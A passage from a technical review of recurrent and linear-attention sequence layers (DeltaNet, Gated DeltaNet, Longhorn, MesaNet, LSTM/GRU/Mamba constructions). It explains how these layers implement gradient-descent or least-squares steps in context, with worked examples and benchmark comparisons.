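The designer chooses the weight $\gamma_i$ of each pair, the class of functions $m$ can come from, and the minimisation method. Linear attention uses equal weights, linear functions and one batch gradient step from zero. Mamba-2 makes the weights decay with age. DeltaNet uses equal weights, as linear attention does, but takes one stochastic gradient step per token. Softmax attention also fits this description. If all keys and queries have length 1, it is a classical local average that gives the most weight to pairs whose keys are close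 to the query.

Linear attention is also least squares, except that it replaces the overlap matrix $\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ with the identity. This avoids a matrix inversion and still gives an exact least-squares solution when the keys are orthonormal.

Wang and colleagues tested linear attention on multi-query associative recall, a benchmark in which the prompt lists cue-response pairs and later repeats some of the cues. They trained a single layer with 64-dimensional keys and a convolution over two tokens. Linear attention solved the task at every sequence length with 64 pairs but could not with 128, because a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 orthogonal keys. A layer that computed the exact least-squares solution still solved the task with 128 pairs.

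The framework is useful for comparing designs, but almost every current sequence layer fits it, so fitting it is weak evidence about what a layer has learned. It also separates two ways a network could run gradient descent. A stack of linear attention layers can take one batch step per layer, while DeltaNet takes one step per token inside a single layer.

### From adaptive filters to language models

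Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, and signal-processing engineers still use it under the name "least mean squares". In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber described systems in which a "slow" network, with weights fixed after training, keeps changing the weights of a "fast" network as the input arrives. In one version, each change is the outer product of two vectors that the slow network produces. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this version is linear attention without the normalisation, where the two vectors are the key and the value, and the fast weights are the state.

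They then replaced the additive write with the delta rule, creating the layer now called DeltaNet. In Widrow and Hoff's terms, the value is the target, the key is the input and $\beta$ is the learning rate, as the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains. The review also mentions a layer based on Oja's rule, another classical learning rule whose update depends on the current weights. Oja's rule finds principal components instead of correcting errors, and the layer did worse than DeltaNet on certain sequence tasks.

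Schlag and colleagues found that linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs, close to the theoretical limit. In a second task, each sequence held 40 pairs whose keys came from a set of only 20, so later values often replaced earlier ones and the model had to return the latest. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule beat the other update rules tested.

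On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the delta rule lowered the test perplexity of a 90-million-parameter linear transformer from 33.0 to 31.5, against 29.6 for a standard transformer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When the researchers stopped resetting the state between segments of text, the additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while DeltaNet's was 29.4.

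The original DeltaNet was slow to train because each write needs the state left by the one before. Yang, Wang and colleagues got round this by writing the state as a sum of outer products with corrected values $u_i$:

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big).$$

In the example, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2 - 1 \times 0.6 = 1.4$. Within a chunk of tokens, these equations form a triangular linear system, which modern hardware can solve largely with matrix multiplications. Only the state at the end of each chunk has to pass to the next one.

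The formula also shows that DeltaNet is linear attention with each value adjusted for what the earlier keys already predict. For fixed keys and step sizes, the output is still linear in the original values, so changing one answer $y_j$ and checking for a proportional change in the prediction would not distinguish the two layers, though reordering the examples could.

Yang, Wang and colleagues used the faster algorithm to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its WikiText perplexity was 16.87, compared with 17.06 for Mamba and 16.85 for a transformer. The recall tests measured how well the models retrieved facts from web pages (SWDE), short passages (SQuAD) and PDF documents (FDA). DeltaNet beat Mamba on all three, by 49.5% to 41.4% on SWDE, 37.4% to 35.2% on SQuAD and 17.2% to 6.2% on FDA. The transformer was far ahead on SWDE and FDA, with 66.6% and 27.4%, but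 scored lowest on SQuAD, with 31.5%.

These numbers don't isolate the delta rule, since DeltaNet's state was twice the size of Mamba's. The cleaner comparison is with gated linear attention (GLA), an additive layer with decay, because the 340-million-parameter versions had states of equal size. With short convolutions in both models, DeltaNet won all three recall tests. Without them, it won on web pages but lost narrowly on SQuAD and clearly on PDFs, by 4.5% to 8.1%. The evidence that the delta rule improves recall in real text is therefore positive but depends on the rest of the layer. It is stronger on synthetic tasks, where DeltaNet scored 100% on two kinds of recall on which Mamba scored about 90%. (On another task in the same suite, which tests memorisation, DeltaNet scored 52.8% and Mamba 89.5%.)

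### Gated DeltaNet and weight decay

DeltaNet can replace one association precisely, but it has no quick way to clear the whole state when the subject changes. Mamba-2 has the opposite problem, since its decay shrinks everything together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(a_t S_{t-1} k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

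The layer shrinks the state by a factor $a_t$, which it computes from the token, and then takes a delta-rule step from the shrunken state. In ordinary training, shrinking the weights at each step is called weight decay, and it corresponds to a penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues show that the layer's update is likewise exactly one gradient step on the squared error plus a penalty on the size of $S$, once the value and the step size are rescaled.

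The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In the "needle" tests, the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long text.

| Test | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 16.56 | 17.71 | 16.42 | 18.53 |
| Common-sense tasks, average (%) | 54.9 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
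| Real-text retrieval, average (%) | 29.8 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 37.0 |
| Needle in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens (%) | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 | – |
| Number hidden in essays, 4,000 tokens (%) | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 | – |
| Long identifier hidden in essays, 2,000 tokens (%) | 47.6 | 47.0 | 84.2 | – |
| Few-shot question classification (%) | 13.0 | 15.5 | 30.0 | 16.9 |

The needle tests separate the two mechanisms well. When the filler is repetitive, the model has almost nothing else to store, so never forgetting works best and plain DeltaNet wins. When the filler is essays, competing material fills the state and decay helps a great deal. Gated DeltaNet's advantage over Mamba-2 mostly disappears on real-text retrieval, where it leads by less than a point. The researchers attribute this to small models' tendency to repeat text, an error that has little to do with the update rule.

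Few-shot classification is the closest of these tests to in-context learning. Gated DeltaNet scores about twice as high on it as either of the two models it combines, but the score doesn't show whether Gated DeltaNet fitted the examples by gradient steps or only kept them available for later layers.

In-context linear regression is more like the repetitive filler than the essays, because old examples stay as useful as new ones. A layer that handles language better could easily do worse at regression.

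### Longhorn's implicit step

An ordinary gradient step uses the error at the old state, and if the key is long it can overshoot. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, instead define the new state as the solution of a small optimisation problem. It has to stay close to the old state and also predict the new value:

$$S_t = \arg\min_S \; \|S - S_{t-1}\|^2 + \beta_t \|S k_t - v_t\|^2 .$$

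Setting the derivative to zero gives $S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_t k_t - v_t) k_t^\top$. This looks like the delta rule, but the error is now the one at the new state, and for that reason the step is called implicit. Multiplying both sides by $k_t$ shows that the new error is the old error divided by $1 + \beta_t \|k_t\|^2$. Substituting this back gives the delta rule with a different step size:

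$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\beta_t}{1 + \beta_t \|k_t\|^2}.$$

For a key of length 2 and $\beta = 1$, the implicit step multiplies the error by $1/5$, while the ordinary step would multiply it by $-3$. DeltaNet avoids this growth in the error by scaling its keys to length 1.

To keep training fast, however, the trained Longhorn models replace the matrix $k_t k_t^\top$ in this update with its diagonal. This removes the terms that account for overlap between coordinates, so each coordinate of the state is updated as if it alone predicted the value. In the worked example, with a step size of 1 for comparison, the diagonal version ends at $(1.84, 1.6)$ and recalls the second value as 2.38, while the full rule recalls it as exactly 2. The trained Longhorn is closer to Mamba with a key-dependent decay than to DeltaNet.

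On multi-query associative recall with a model width of 64, Longhorn was the only SSM in the comparison with near-perfect recall at sequence lengths up to 512 (DeltaNet was not included). At 1.3 billion parameters, it matched Mamba's perplexity with roughly 1.8 times less training data. Their average scores on eight standard benchmarks were almost the same, 52.35% for Longhorn and 52.25% for Mamba. These results support the layer's design, but they can't show that solving the regression problem caused the gains, because the layer solves it only approximately.

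### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, the single number $\beta_t$ controls both how much of the old answer to remove and how much of the new value to add. Several recent layers loosen this. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Kimi Team's Kimi Linear architecture of 2025, keeps the single $\beta_t$ but gives each coordinate of the key its own decay. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) separates the addresses at which the layer erases and writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses one vector of gates, $b_t$, for erasing and another, $w_t$, for writing. With $\bar{S}$ for the state after decay, its update is

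$$S_t = \bar{S} - (\bar{S} e_t - z_t)\,k_t^\top, \qquad e_t = b_t \odot k_t, \quad z_t = w_t \odot v_t .$$

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that this recurrence is Kimi Delta Attention when every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, and Gated DeltaNet when all coordinates also share one decay.

With unequal erase gates, the update is no longer a plain gradient step, because the layer measures its error with $e_t$ but writes along $k_t$, whereas the gradient of $\tfrac12\|S e_t - z_t\|^2$ points along $e_t$. If no erase gate is zero, dividing each coordinate of $e_t$ by its gate recovers $k_t$. The update is then a preconditioned gradient step, with a separate step size for each coordinate that changes from token to token. When a gate reaches zero, the correction for that coordinate disappears. In the worked example, closing only the first erase gate at the second token gives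 $(2.2, 1.6)$, the same as the additive result. A trained Gated DeltaNet-2 could therefore fall anywhere between the delta rule and linear attention, and determining where requires inspecting its gate values.

### Larger steps and exact solutions

DeltaNet's state is a linear function from keys to values. Test-time training layers (Sun et al., 2024) allow the state to be a small neural network and update its weights by gradient steps as tokens arrive. Taking those steps one at a time would be very slow, so the layer computes the gradients for a whole block of tokens at the block's starting state, then applies them together.

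Block size matters even for a linear state. The layer is DeltaNet when each block holds one token, and linear attention when one block holds the entire prompt and the state starts at zero. In the example, the two gradients, both taken at zero, add up to $(2.2, 1.6)$. Titans, a later design, adds momentum to such updates, and DeltaProduct takes several steps per token.

Another option is to stop stepping and solve the regression. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, do this with a layer that keeps two running sums, both with decay $a_t$:

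$$G_t = a_t G_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t .$$

$G_t$ is the usual state of gated linear attention. $H_t$ records how the keys overlap, and $\Lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the inverse stable. For the two pairs in the example, without decay and with all $\beta_t = 1$,

$$G = (2.2,\ 1.6), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G H^{-1} = (1,\ 1.75),$$

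which is the least-squares state from the table. This is the matrix inverse that a single linear attention layer cannot compute. The order of the pairs does not matter unless there is decay, and the layer doesn't need to store the pairs themselves.

An earlier version of the layer updated the inverse token by token, which was slow to train and became unstable with decay. MesaNet instead uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver for linear systems. With zero iterations, the layer is equivalent to gated linear attention. With $k$ iterations, it needs roughly $k$ times as many operations as Mamba-2, and the speed tests at one billion parameters used 15 or 30 iterations. The layer performs gradient-based optimisation when it reads its state, while its writes remain purely additive.

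von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters. All three had lower perplexity than Mamba-2, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and a transformer built on the same base architecture. The MesaNets also beat the other recurrent models on benchmarks of in-context learning and recall, though transformers kept their lead in recall. Recurrent models gained mostly on tokens early in a sequence and transformers on later ones, so similar perplexities can hide quite different uses of the context.

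*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) also solves a regression over past tokens, with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) and gradual forgetting. The paper contrasts this with Mamba-2, Longhorn and Gated DeltaNet, whose objectives involve only the current token. It also notes that the solution is optimal only among layers with a linear memory.

### Recalling values and fitting the user's examples

To run online gradient descent on a user's regression task, DeltaNet needs $k_i = x_i$, $v_i = y_i$ and $q = x_q$. Some weights achieve this, so the first of the four claims, that the architecture can represent the algorithm, holds more directly for DeltaNet than for any other layer discussed so far. In a trained model, however, the keys, values and queries come from learned matrices, and the state update is a gradient step whatever those matrices contain. Even a DeltaNet with random weights performs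 exact gradient descent, but on the task of predicting one random projection of the tokens from another, not on the user's task.

Prompts with alternating tokens illustrate the difficulty. Wang and colleagues' construction for associative recall uses the short convolution to make the previous token the key and the current token the value. For the prompt $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, this stores the useful pairs $x_1 \to y_1$ and $x_2 \to y_2$, but also the irrelevant pair $y_1 \to x_2$. In the recall task, orthogonal token embeddings keep such pairs from interfering. A regression model would need an equivalent safeguard, such as a step size near zero whenever the current token is an $x$, or a key matrix that ignores the $y$ tokens. DeltaNet can learn either, but its update rule doesn't require it to. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether training on regression prompts produces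 such a safeguard.

The benchmark results are only indirect evidence on this. They suggest that trained models put useful associations into their keys and values, since layers that correct for overlapping keys often recall better. But recall tests query the state with keys it has already stored, while regression requires predictions for new inputs. After the single pair $(1, 0) \to 1$, every state of the form $(1, s)$ recalls the value perfectly, so a recall benchmark can't distinguish between them. Yet these states predict $s$ for the new input $(0, 1)$, and $s$ can be any number. The delta rule starting from a zero state gives $s = 0$, as does the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

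## How a gated recurrence can be built to compute a gradient step

Linear attention and DeltaNet both have a matrix for a state, and both multiply a value by a key as part of their design. A plain gated recurrence has neither feature. Its state is a list of numbers that don't mix inside the recurrence, and its only multiplications are the elementwise ones in its gates. It can still compute the one-step prediction, and two papers prove this by writing down suitable weights. Zucchet and colleagues turn a gated recurrence into linear attention, which covers prompts where each token holds a full $(x, y)$ pair. Sushma, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Models Can Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, handle prompts where $x$ and $y$ arrive in alternating tokens. (The current version of their paper is *Learning in the Recurrent State*, and it calls the layer GRIL.)

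### Linear attention from elementwise gates

In the gated network of Zucchet and colleagues, the gate before the recurrence can multiply values by keys, and the gate after it can apply the running sum of these products to the query. A neuron with decay $\lambda = 1$ can keep this sum because it retains past inputs in full. The output gate receives only the hidden state, so the state must also carry the current query without mixing it with earlier ones. A neuron with $\lambda = 0$ does this because it retains only the current token.

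For tokens of dimension $d = 2$, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the rows of the value matrix, and likewise $K_1, K_2$ and $Q_1, Q_2$ for keys and queries. Append a constant 1 to each token. The construction uses six hidden neurons:

$$W_x^{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} V_1 & 0 \\ V_1 & 0 \\ V_2 & 0 \\ V_2 & 0 \\ Q_1 & 0 \\ Q_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_m^{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} K_1 & 0 \\ K_2 & 0 \\ K_1 & 0 \\ K_2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

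The last column of each matrix multiplies the constant. The input gate applies both matrices to the token and multiplies the results row by row, which gives

$$g^{\text{in}}(u_t) = (v_1 k_1,\; v_1 k_2,\; v_2 k_1,\; v_2 k_2,\; q_1,\; q_2).$$

The first four neurons add up these products, so together they hold the linear attention state $S$, written out as a list. The last two hold the current query, which the gate has multiplied by 1. On the output side, one matrix picks out the entries of $S$ and the other lines up the matching entries of the query:

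$$W_x^{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_m^{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output gate therefore produces $S_{11}q_1$, $S_{12}q_2$, $S_{21}q_1$ and $S_{22}q_2$. The readout $D$ sums the first two to get the first entry of $Sq$ and the last two to get the second. $Sq$ is exactly the output of linear attention.

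These matrices fit the smallest regression task, where $x$ and $y are single numbers and each token is $u = (x, y)$. Let the key and the query both be $(x, 0)$ and the value be $(0, y)$. Suppose the hidden weight is 2, the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the query token is $(3, 0)$. The third neuron accumulates $v_2 k_1 = yx$, so it holds 2 after the first example and 10 after the second. It stays at 10 after the query token, which has $y = 0$. The fifth neuron holds the current $x$, which is now 3. Their product is 30, and scaling the value matrix by $\eta = 1/5$ turns this into 6, the right answer. With one-dimensional inputs, a single gradient step with the right $\eta$ is always exact. The other four neurons stay at zero.

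Earlier theorems showed that linear recurrences with a nonlinear readout can approximate a very wide class of functions, but only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. This construction is exact and finite, so it is possible to count the neurons it needs.

### The cost in neurons and weights

In general, the construction needs $d^2 + d$ hidden neurons, one for each entry of $S$ and one for each entry of the query. Each output-gate matrix has $d^2$ rows and $d^2 + d$ columns, so the number of parameters grows as $d^4$. The following totals include every entry of every matrix but not the decays.

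| Layer | Parameters | $d = 2$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $3d^2$ | 12 | 1,200 |
| Gated recurrence, output gate | $2d^4 + 5d^3 + 4d^2 + 2d$ | 92 | 361,640 |
| Gated recurrence, side gate | $4d^3$ | 32 | 32,000 |

Almost all of these entries are zero. At $d = 20$, only 800 of the 336,000 entries in the two output-gate matrices are nonzero. The side gate in the last row avoids much of this waste by multiplying the state directly by a function of the current token, $o_t = D\,[(W^{\text{side}} u_t) \odot h_t]$. The query then doesn't have to pass through the state, so the construction no longer needs the $\lambda = 0$ neurons or the largest matrices.

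Zucchet and colleagues also reduce the number of neurons. The output of linear attention depends on the key and query matrices only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, so different pairs of matrices can define the same layer. If the value matrix is invertible, one can replace the key matrix with it and adjust the query matrix to keep the product unchanged. Keys then equal values, so every write $v v^\top$ is symmetric and the entries below the diagonal of $S$ duplicate those above it. Dropping the duplicates leaves $d(d+1)/2 + d$ neurons, which is 5 instead of 6 for $d = 2$, and 230 instead of 420 for $d = 20$.

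The trick doesn't apply to regression, where the value matrix discards $x$ and so has no inverse. But regression allows a bigger saving, because its matrices have low rank. The number of neurons needed is then at most

$$\operatorname{rank}(W_K^\top W_Q)\,\big(\operatorname{rank}(W_V) + 1\big).$$

In the small example both ranks are 1, and the formula gives the two neurons that were active. For inputs with 20 coordinates and a single number $y$, it gives 40 neurons, 20 for the sum of $y_i x_i$ and 20 for the query. The full construction would use 462, since each token has 21 entries. With 40 neurons, the output-gate matrices need only 1,600 entries in total. Regression with a single number $y$ therefore avoids the $d^4$ growth in matrix entries, but this growth returns if $y$ has as many coordinates as $x$, because the state must then hold a full matrix of products.

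Linear attention can't in turn implement every gated recurrence. A linear attention layer can sum past tokens or pass on the current one, but it can't reproduce a neuron with a decay of, say, 0.9. Zucchet and colleagues show that it can if each row of the attention state has its own decay. When the value is the token $u_t$, the key is a vector of ones and every entry of the query is $1/d$, the output follows $o_t = \lambda \odot o_{t-1} + u_t$.

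### LSTMs, GRUs and LRUs

The gated network above is a simplified model, so Zucchet and colleagues ask which standard recurrent layers can do the same. The answer depends on where the multiplications occur in each layer.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, keeps a cell state $c_t$ and updates it as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

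The gates $f_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ are sigmoids of linear functions of the token and the previous output $h_{t-1}$, and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is a tanh of another linear function of the same inputs. One layer can implement linear attention if it ignores $h_{t-1}$, $\tilde c_t$ carries the key, $g_t$ carries the value, and the forget gate $f_t$ stays at 1. The cell state then sums the key-value products. Because the output gate $o_t$ depends on the current token, it can carry the query and multiply the sum directly, as a side gate does.

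The remaining difficulty is that tanh and the sigmoid are nonlinear. With small weights, $\tanh(z)$ is close to $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + z/4$ (at $z = 0.1$, the sigmoid is 0.52498 and the approximation 0.525). Because of the $\tfrac12$, a value gate adds half the key to every product. A second copy of the unit, with its gate fixed at $\tfrac12$, accumulates only this unwanted part, and the readout can subtract it. The output gate has the same problem, so four copies of each unit are enough to isolate the term that contains key, value and query. Larger readout weights then restore the scale. The LSTM can therefore approximate linear attention arbitrarily closely, but never equals it.

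The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, merges the forget gate and the input gate into one:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .$$

To write a key-value product in a GRU, $z_t$ would have to carry one factor and the candidate $\tilde h_t$ the other. But $1 - z_t$ also multiplies the old state, so every write erases part of the running sum, and how much it erases depends on the current token. If $z_t$ is always 1, $\tilde h_t$ can carry the old state forward, which gives a linear recurrence, but then there is no gate left to form the product. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that stacking GRU layers does not help.

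Although a GRU has no gate that does the multiplication directly, a stack of GRUs could still approximate linear attention. With $z_t = 1$ and no input from the old state, a GRU layer is an ordinary tanh layer. Four tanh units with small weights can approximate the product of two numbers, because tanh is curved away from zero and $(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$. The stack could therefore form the products in one layer, sum them in the next and multiply by the query in a third, in the same small-weight limit that the LSTM construction uses.

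The linear recurrent unit (LRU), introduced in 2023, has a diagonal linear recurrence followed by a gate, with no multiplicative interaction before the recurrence. A single layer can therefore sum only linear functions of the tokens. With two layers, the output gate of the first can form the key-value products, provided that layer's recurrence passes on only the current token. The second layer then sums the products and applies the query. An LRU with an added input gate needs only one layer.

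| Standard layer | Layers needed for linear attention | Product of key and value | Product with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | 2 | Output gate of the first layer | Output gate of the second layer |
| LRU with an added input gate | 1 | Input gate | Output gate |
| LSTM | 1 | Input gate and candidate | Output gate |
| Mamba | 1 | $B_t$ times the input | $C_t$, or the output gate |
| GRU | – | No suitable gate | No suitable gate |

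A gradient step is easiest to build in Mamba because all channels share the vector $B_t$. The products $B_t u_t^{(i)}$ therefore form an outer product automatically, without the repeated rows that make the elementwise construction so large. However, Mamba's read multiplies the state only by functions of the token, whereas the simplified gated network can multiply two parts of its own state together, so imitating that network takes two Mamba layers. Gu and Dao found that removing the input dependence of $B_t$ makes Mamba worse at language modelling. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect the loss of key-value products, which is plausible, but the change also removes other abilities.

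### Alternating tokens and a window of three

So far each token has contained both $x$ and $y$. If they come in alternating tokens instead, a recurrence has to combine $x_t$ and $y_t$ before it can write $y_t x_t^\top$. To predict the next answer in the same step, it also needs the next input $x_{t+1}$.

The simplest version of the proof by Sushma and colleagues assumes that the product $x_t y_t$ has been computed in advance. Its tokens are $[x_t y_t,\; x_{t+1}]$, so the recurrence only has to add up the first half of each token and multiply the total by the second half. The general version starts from the plain alternating sequence of inputs and targets. It slides a three-token window along the prompt two tokens at a time, so that every window holds one complete example and the next input.

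Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ both have $f$ coordinates (a shorter one can be padded with zeros). The window is a matrix with three columns, $X_t = [x_t,\; y_t,\; x_{t+1}]$, and the layer computes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + X_t\, C X_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \frac{\eta}{t}\, S_t\, X_t\, c,$$

with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0 \\ 1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The single 1 in $C$ pairs the second column of the window with the first, so the write is $y_t x_t^\top$. The vector $c$ selects the third column, so the read applies the state to $x_{t+1}$. If $S_0 = 0$, the output is the prediction after one gradient step on the average loss over the first $t$ examples.

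This example reuses the earlier regression prompt, with hidden weights $(2, 1)$, three examples and the query $(1, 2)$. Since $y$ is a single number, only one row of the state matters.

| Step | Window | Written to the state | State | Next input | Output before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), 2, (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1), 1, (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
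| 3 | (1, 1), 3, (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | 13 |

With $\eta = 1$, the scaling at the third step is $1/3$ and the prediction is $13/3$, as it was for linear attention. The layer also predicts the answer for each example just before seeing it, although the training loss in the regression task includes only the last prediction. The factor $1/t$ changes as examples arrive, but if all prompts have the same length, its final value is a constant that the read weights can include.

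$C$ and $c$ contain 12 numbers in total, whatever the value of $f$. The rest of the learned parameters, of order $f^2$, are the decays of the individual state entries and the matrices that project each token, which the construction sets to the identity. Sushma and colleagues contrast this with order $f^4$ for the gated network of Zucchet and colleagues and attribute the reduction to the window. Much of the reduction, though, comes from giving the layer a matrix state with a built-in outer product, while the window brings $x$ and $y$ together. Linear attention has the same kind of state and also needs only order $f^2$ parameters once each token contains both $x$ and $y$.

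### More than one step

After the first step the weights are no longer zero, and the gradient depends on how wrong the current predictions are. For a linear predictor with weight matrix $W$, the gradient of the summed squared error is

$$\sum_i (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top = W H_t - S_t, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i \le t} x_i x_i^\top .$$

The layer therefore needs a second running sum, $H_t$, which records how the inputs overlap. GRIL gets it from a second recurrence that uses the same window, with the single 1 of $C$ moved to the top-left corner so that the write is $x_t x_t^\top$. One layer then carries out one step,

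$$W_l = W_{l-1} + \beta\,(S_t - W_{l-1} H_t), \qquad \beta = \eta/t,$$

and a stack of $L$ layers carries out $L$ steps. These are the same two sums that MesaNet keeps, and again all the correcting happens at the read. A recurrence can thus take many gradient steps without ever writing an error to its state, as long as it stores $H_t$.

Both sums depend only on the prompt, so every layer would compute the same ones. Sushma and colleagues point out that a single block could compute them once and then repeat the update as often as desired, though they did not test this. The repetition doesn't even need $W$. Start with the query, $r_0 = x_q$, and apply

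$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \beta H r_k, \qquad \hat y_q = \beta\, S\,(r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{L-1}).$$

Each extra step requires one matrix-vector multiplication, which takes on the order of $f^2$ operations, whereas updating $W$ explicitly would require on the order of $f^3$.

In the example, $S = (5, 4)$ and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\beta = 1/3$, the first step predicts 4.33. Then $r_1 = (-1/3, 1/3)$, so the second step lowers the prediction to 4.22, and the third lowers it to 4.15. For this query, each step removes a third of the remaining error, so the predictions approach 4, the least-squares answer. A penalty on large weights needs no new recurrence, because its gradient depends only on $W$ and the layer can add that gradient at the read.

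### Why the nonlinear version is only approximate

Sushma and colleagues extend the layer to predictors of the form $\hat y = \phi(w^\top x)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, by adding a small feedforward network that transforms the state. This cannot be exact in general. At $w = 0$, the negative gradient of the squared error is

$$\phi'(0) \sum_i \big(y_i - \phi(0)\big)\, x_i = \phi'(0) \Big( \sum_i y_i x_i - \phi(0) \sum_i x_i \Big),$$

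and the state has kept only $\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a sigmoid, $\phi(0) = \tfrac12$, so the second sum matters.

With single-number inputs, a prompt containing the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ and a prompt containing $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ both give $\sum_i y_i x_i = 1$, so the layer ends in the same state. But the correct gradient step raises the weight for the first prompt and leaves it at zero for the second. A network that receives only this state cannot give the right answer to both, although it can learn a compromise that works well for the prompts it trains on.

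Replacing $y_i$ with $y_i - \tfrac12$ would correct the first step. The same idea gives an exact first step for classification with the cross-entropy loss, where zero weights assign equal probability to every class and the error is the label minus a constant. Later steps are harder because, once $w$ is not zero, the gradient contains each example's $\phi(w^\top x_i)$, and the layer can't recover those values from a few fixed sums. In the linear case, $H_t$ is enough because the predictions $W x_i$ are linear in the inputs.

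### The window and Mamba's short convolution

Mamba also mixes neighbouring tokens before its recurrence, using a short convolution that can serve as the window. The write $y_t x_t^\top$ uses a value from one token back and a key from two tokens back, while the query comes from the current token. A convolution of width three with a single non-zero coefficient can shift a channel by zero, one or two tokens, depending on the coefficient's position. Since Mamba has a separate filter for each channel, it could copy each token into three groups of channels and shift each group by a different amount. The convolution is followed by a SiLU function, but two channels with opposite signs can recover the original number because $\text{SiLU}(z) - \text{SiLU}(-z) = z$. A full construction would also have to hold the step size and the output gate constant.

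Sushma and colleagues acknowledge that GRIL, with one such shift each for keys, values and queries, is linear attention with a short convolution. Their layer is more general when $C$ has several non-zero entries, because it can then write a weighted sum of products between different pairs of tokens. A single product of two filtered vectors can't always reproduce such a sum.

The more important difference is that Mamba's convolution has a stride of one token, so the state also includes irrelevant products such as $x_2 y_1^\top$. DeltaNet has the same problem with alternating tokens. In the example, padding each $y$ with a zero and using a stride of one changes the relevant row from $(5, 4)$ to $(6, 4)$ and the prediction from $13/3$ to $14/3$. For random inputs with mean zero, the extra products average out and act as noise.

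If $x$ and $y$ occupy separate coordinates, the value matrix can zero out the $x$ tokens, which removes the problem. Two neighbouring tokens are then enough. The layer writes when $y_t$ arrives, just after $x_t$, and reads when $x_{t+1}$ arrives. The three-token window is needed when $x$ and $y$ look alike, or when the layer must write and read in the same step.

Arda and colleagues prove that a one-layer SSM with fixed decay needs a convolution of width $K + 1$ when each answer arrives $K$ steps after its input.

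The position of the convolution matters as well as its width. *Mamba-3* replaces the usual short convolution on the inputs to the recurrence with one on the product $B_t u_t$ inside it. Both factors of each product still come from the same token, so blending two neighbouring products never multiplies $y_t$ by $x_t$. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ arrive as alternating tokens, a single Mamba-3 layer without the usual convolution could not write $y_t x_t^\top$, and an earlier layer would have to join the pairs first. The change works well for language modelling, where models have many layers that can do this.

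### What the proofs take for granted

Both constructions rely on exact memory, with $\lambda = 1$, which most real layers can only approach. The LRU's parametrisation keeps the magnitude of every decay below 1. An LSTM's forget gate is a sigmoid, which reaches 1 only for an infinite bias. With a bias of 5, the cell state keeps 51% of its content after 100 tokens, and with a bias of 10 it keeps 99.5%. Mamba's decay is also always below 1. A smaller step size $\Delta_t$ preserves more of the old state but weakens new examples, while moving the learned coefficient $A$ towards zero slows forgetting without weakening them. With imperfect memory, the constructions still compute a gradient step, but it is the discounted one described earlier.

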